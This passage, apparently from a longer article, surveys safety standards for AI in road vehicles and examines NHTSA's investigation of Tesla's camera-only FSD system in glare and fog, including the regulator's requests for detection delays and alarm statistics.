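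ISO 21448 (2022) is the international standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without a component failure, such as when a camera works normally but the software misinterprets its images. Manufacturers who follow it identify the conditions that trigger such hazards and define their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is specific to AI in road vehicles and also covers safety measures while the vehicle is in use.

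UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The argument must cover what happens when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, but the standard sets no general pass mark for performance.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning includes an objective for monitoring whether inputs stay within the intended operating boundaries, in distribution as well as range. A conformal test could serve as evidence that a system meets this objective, but the applicant would still have to justify the assumption of exchangeability and show that the monitor detects the shifts that matter.

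These editions let the developer choose the method. None of them prescribes a conformal test or a general false-alarm limit for shift detectors, so the numbers have to come from a safety analysis of the particular system, such as the budget above.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and brakes under a driver's supervision and uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into FSD after four reported crashes in poor visibility.

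NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation in March, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, both of which count as misses in a safety budget.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection program one day after it reported the fatal crash. By its analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. That fraction can't be used to estimate the share of dangerous conditions the new version catches, because the list contains only drives that ended in a crash and omits those on which the alert came in time.

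The list may also be incomplete. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a miss rate requires counting all drives in which visibility became dangerously poor, including those that ended safely.

The case also shows why a shift detector can't replace a check on the sensors. If a manufacturer calibrates on millions of drives, many of them will include fog, so a conformal detector may raise few alarms in fog, even when it hides the car ahead from the camera. The vehicle has to test both whether the image is unusual and whether it contains enough information for driving.

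In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the regulator asks Tesla for much of what a safety budget needs. For each condition in which the system hands control to the driver, Tesla has to give four time intervals:

1. From the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it.
2. From recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged.
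3. From detection until the driver receives an alert.
4. From the alert until the system disengages.

The first interval is the detection delay, and the last is the warning time the driver gets before taking over. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognise. For two versions of the detection program, it requests the alarm threshold, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences. In the letter, NHTSA doesn't set a maximum for any of these figures or request a proven bound.

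In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In the letter, NHTSA also asks why, and requests any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers can more easily overlook real ones. According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves.

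NHTSA also asks how Tesla has reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether the changes led to more misses. On the day of the letter, the regulator closed a separate 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That suggests each unnecessary braking event carries a small crash risk, which would be a reason to tolerate more false alarms to get fewer misses. But the braking in those cars didn't necessarily come from a visibility alarm, so the risk could be different for a car that brakes in fog.

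The visibility investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and has reached the engineering analysis stage, which typically precedes a recall (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers to the agency's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about the trade-off between unnecessary braking and misses. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or an end to the investigation.
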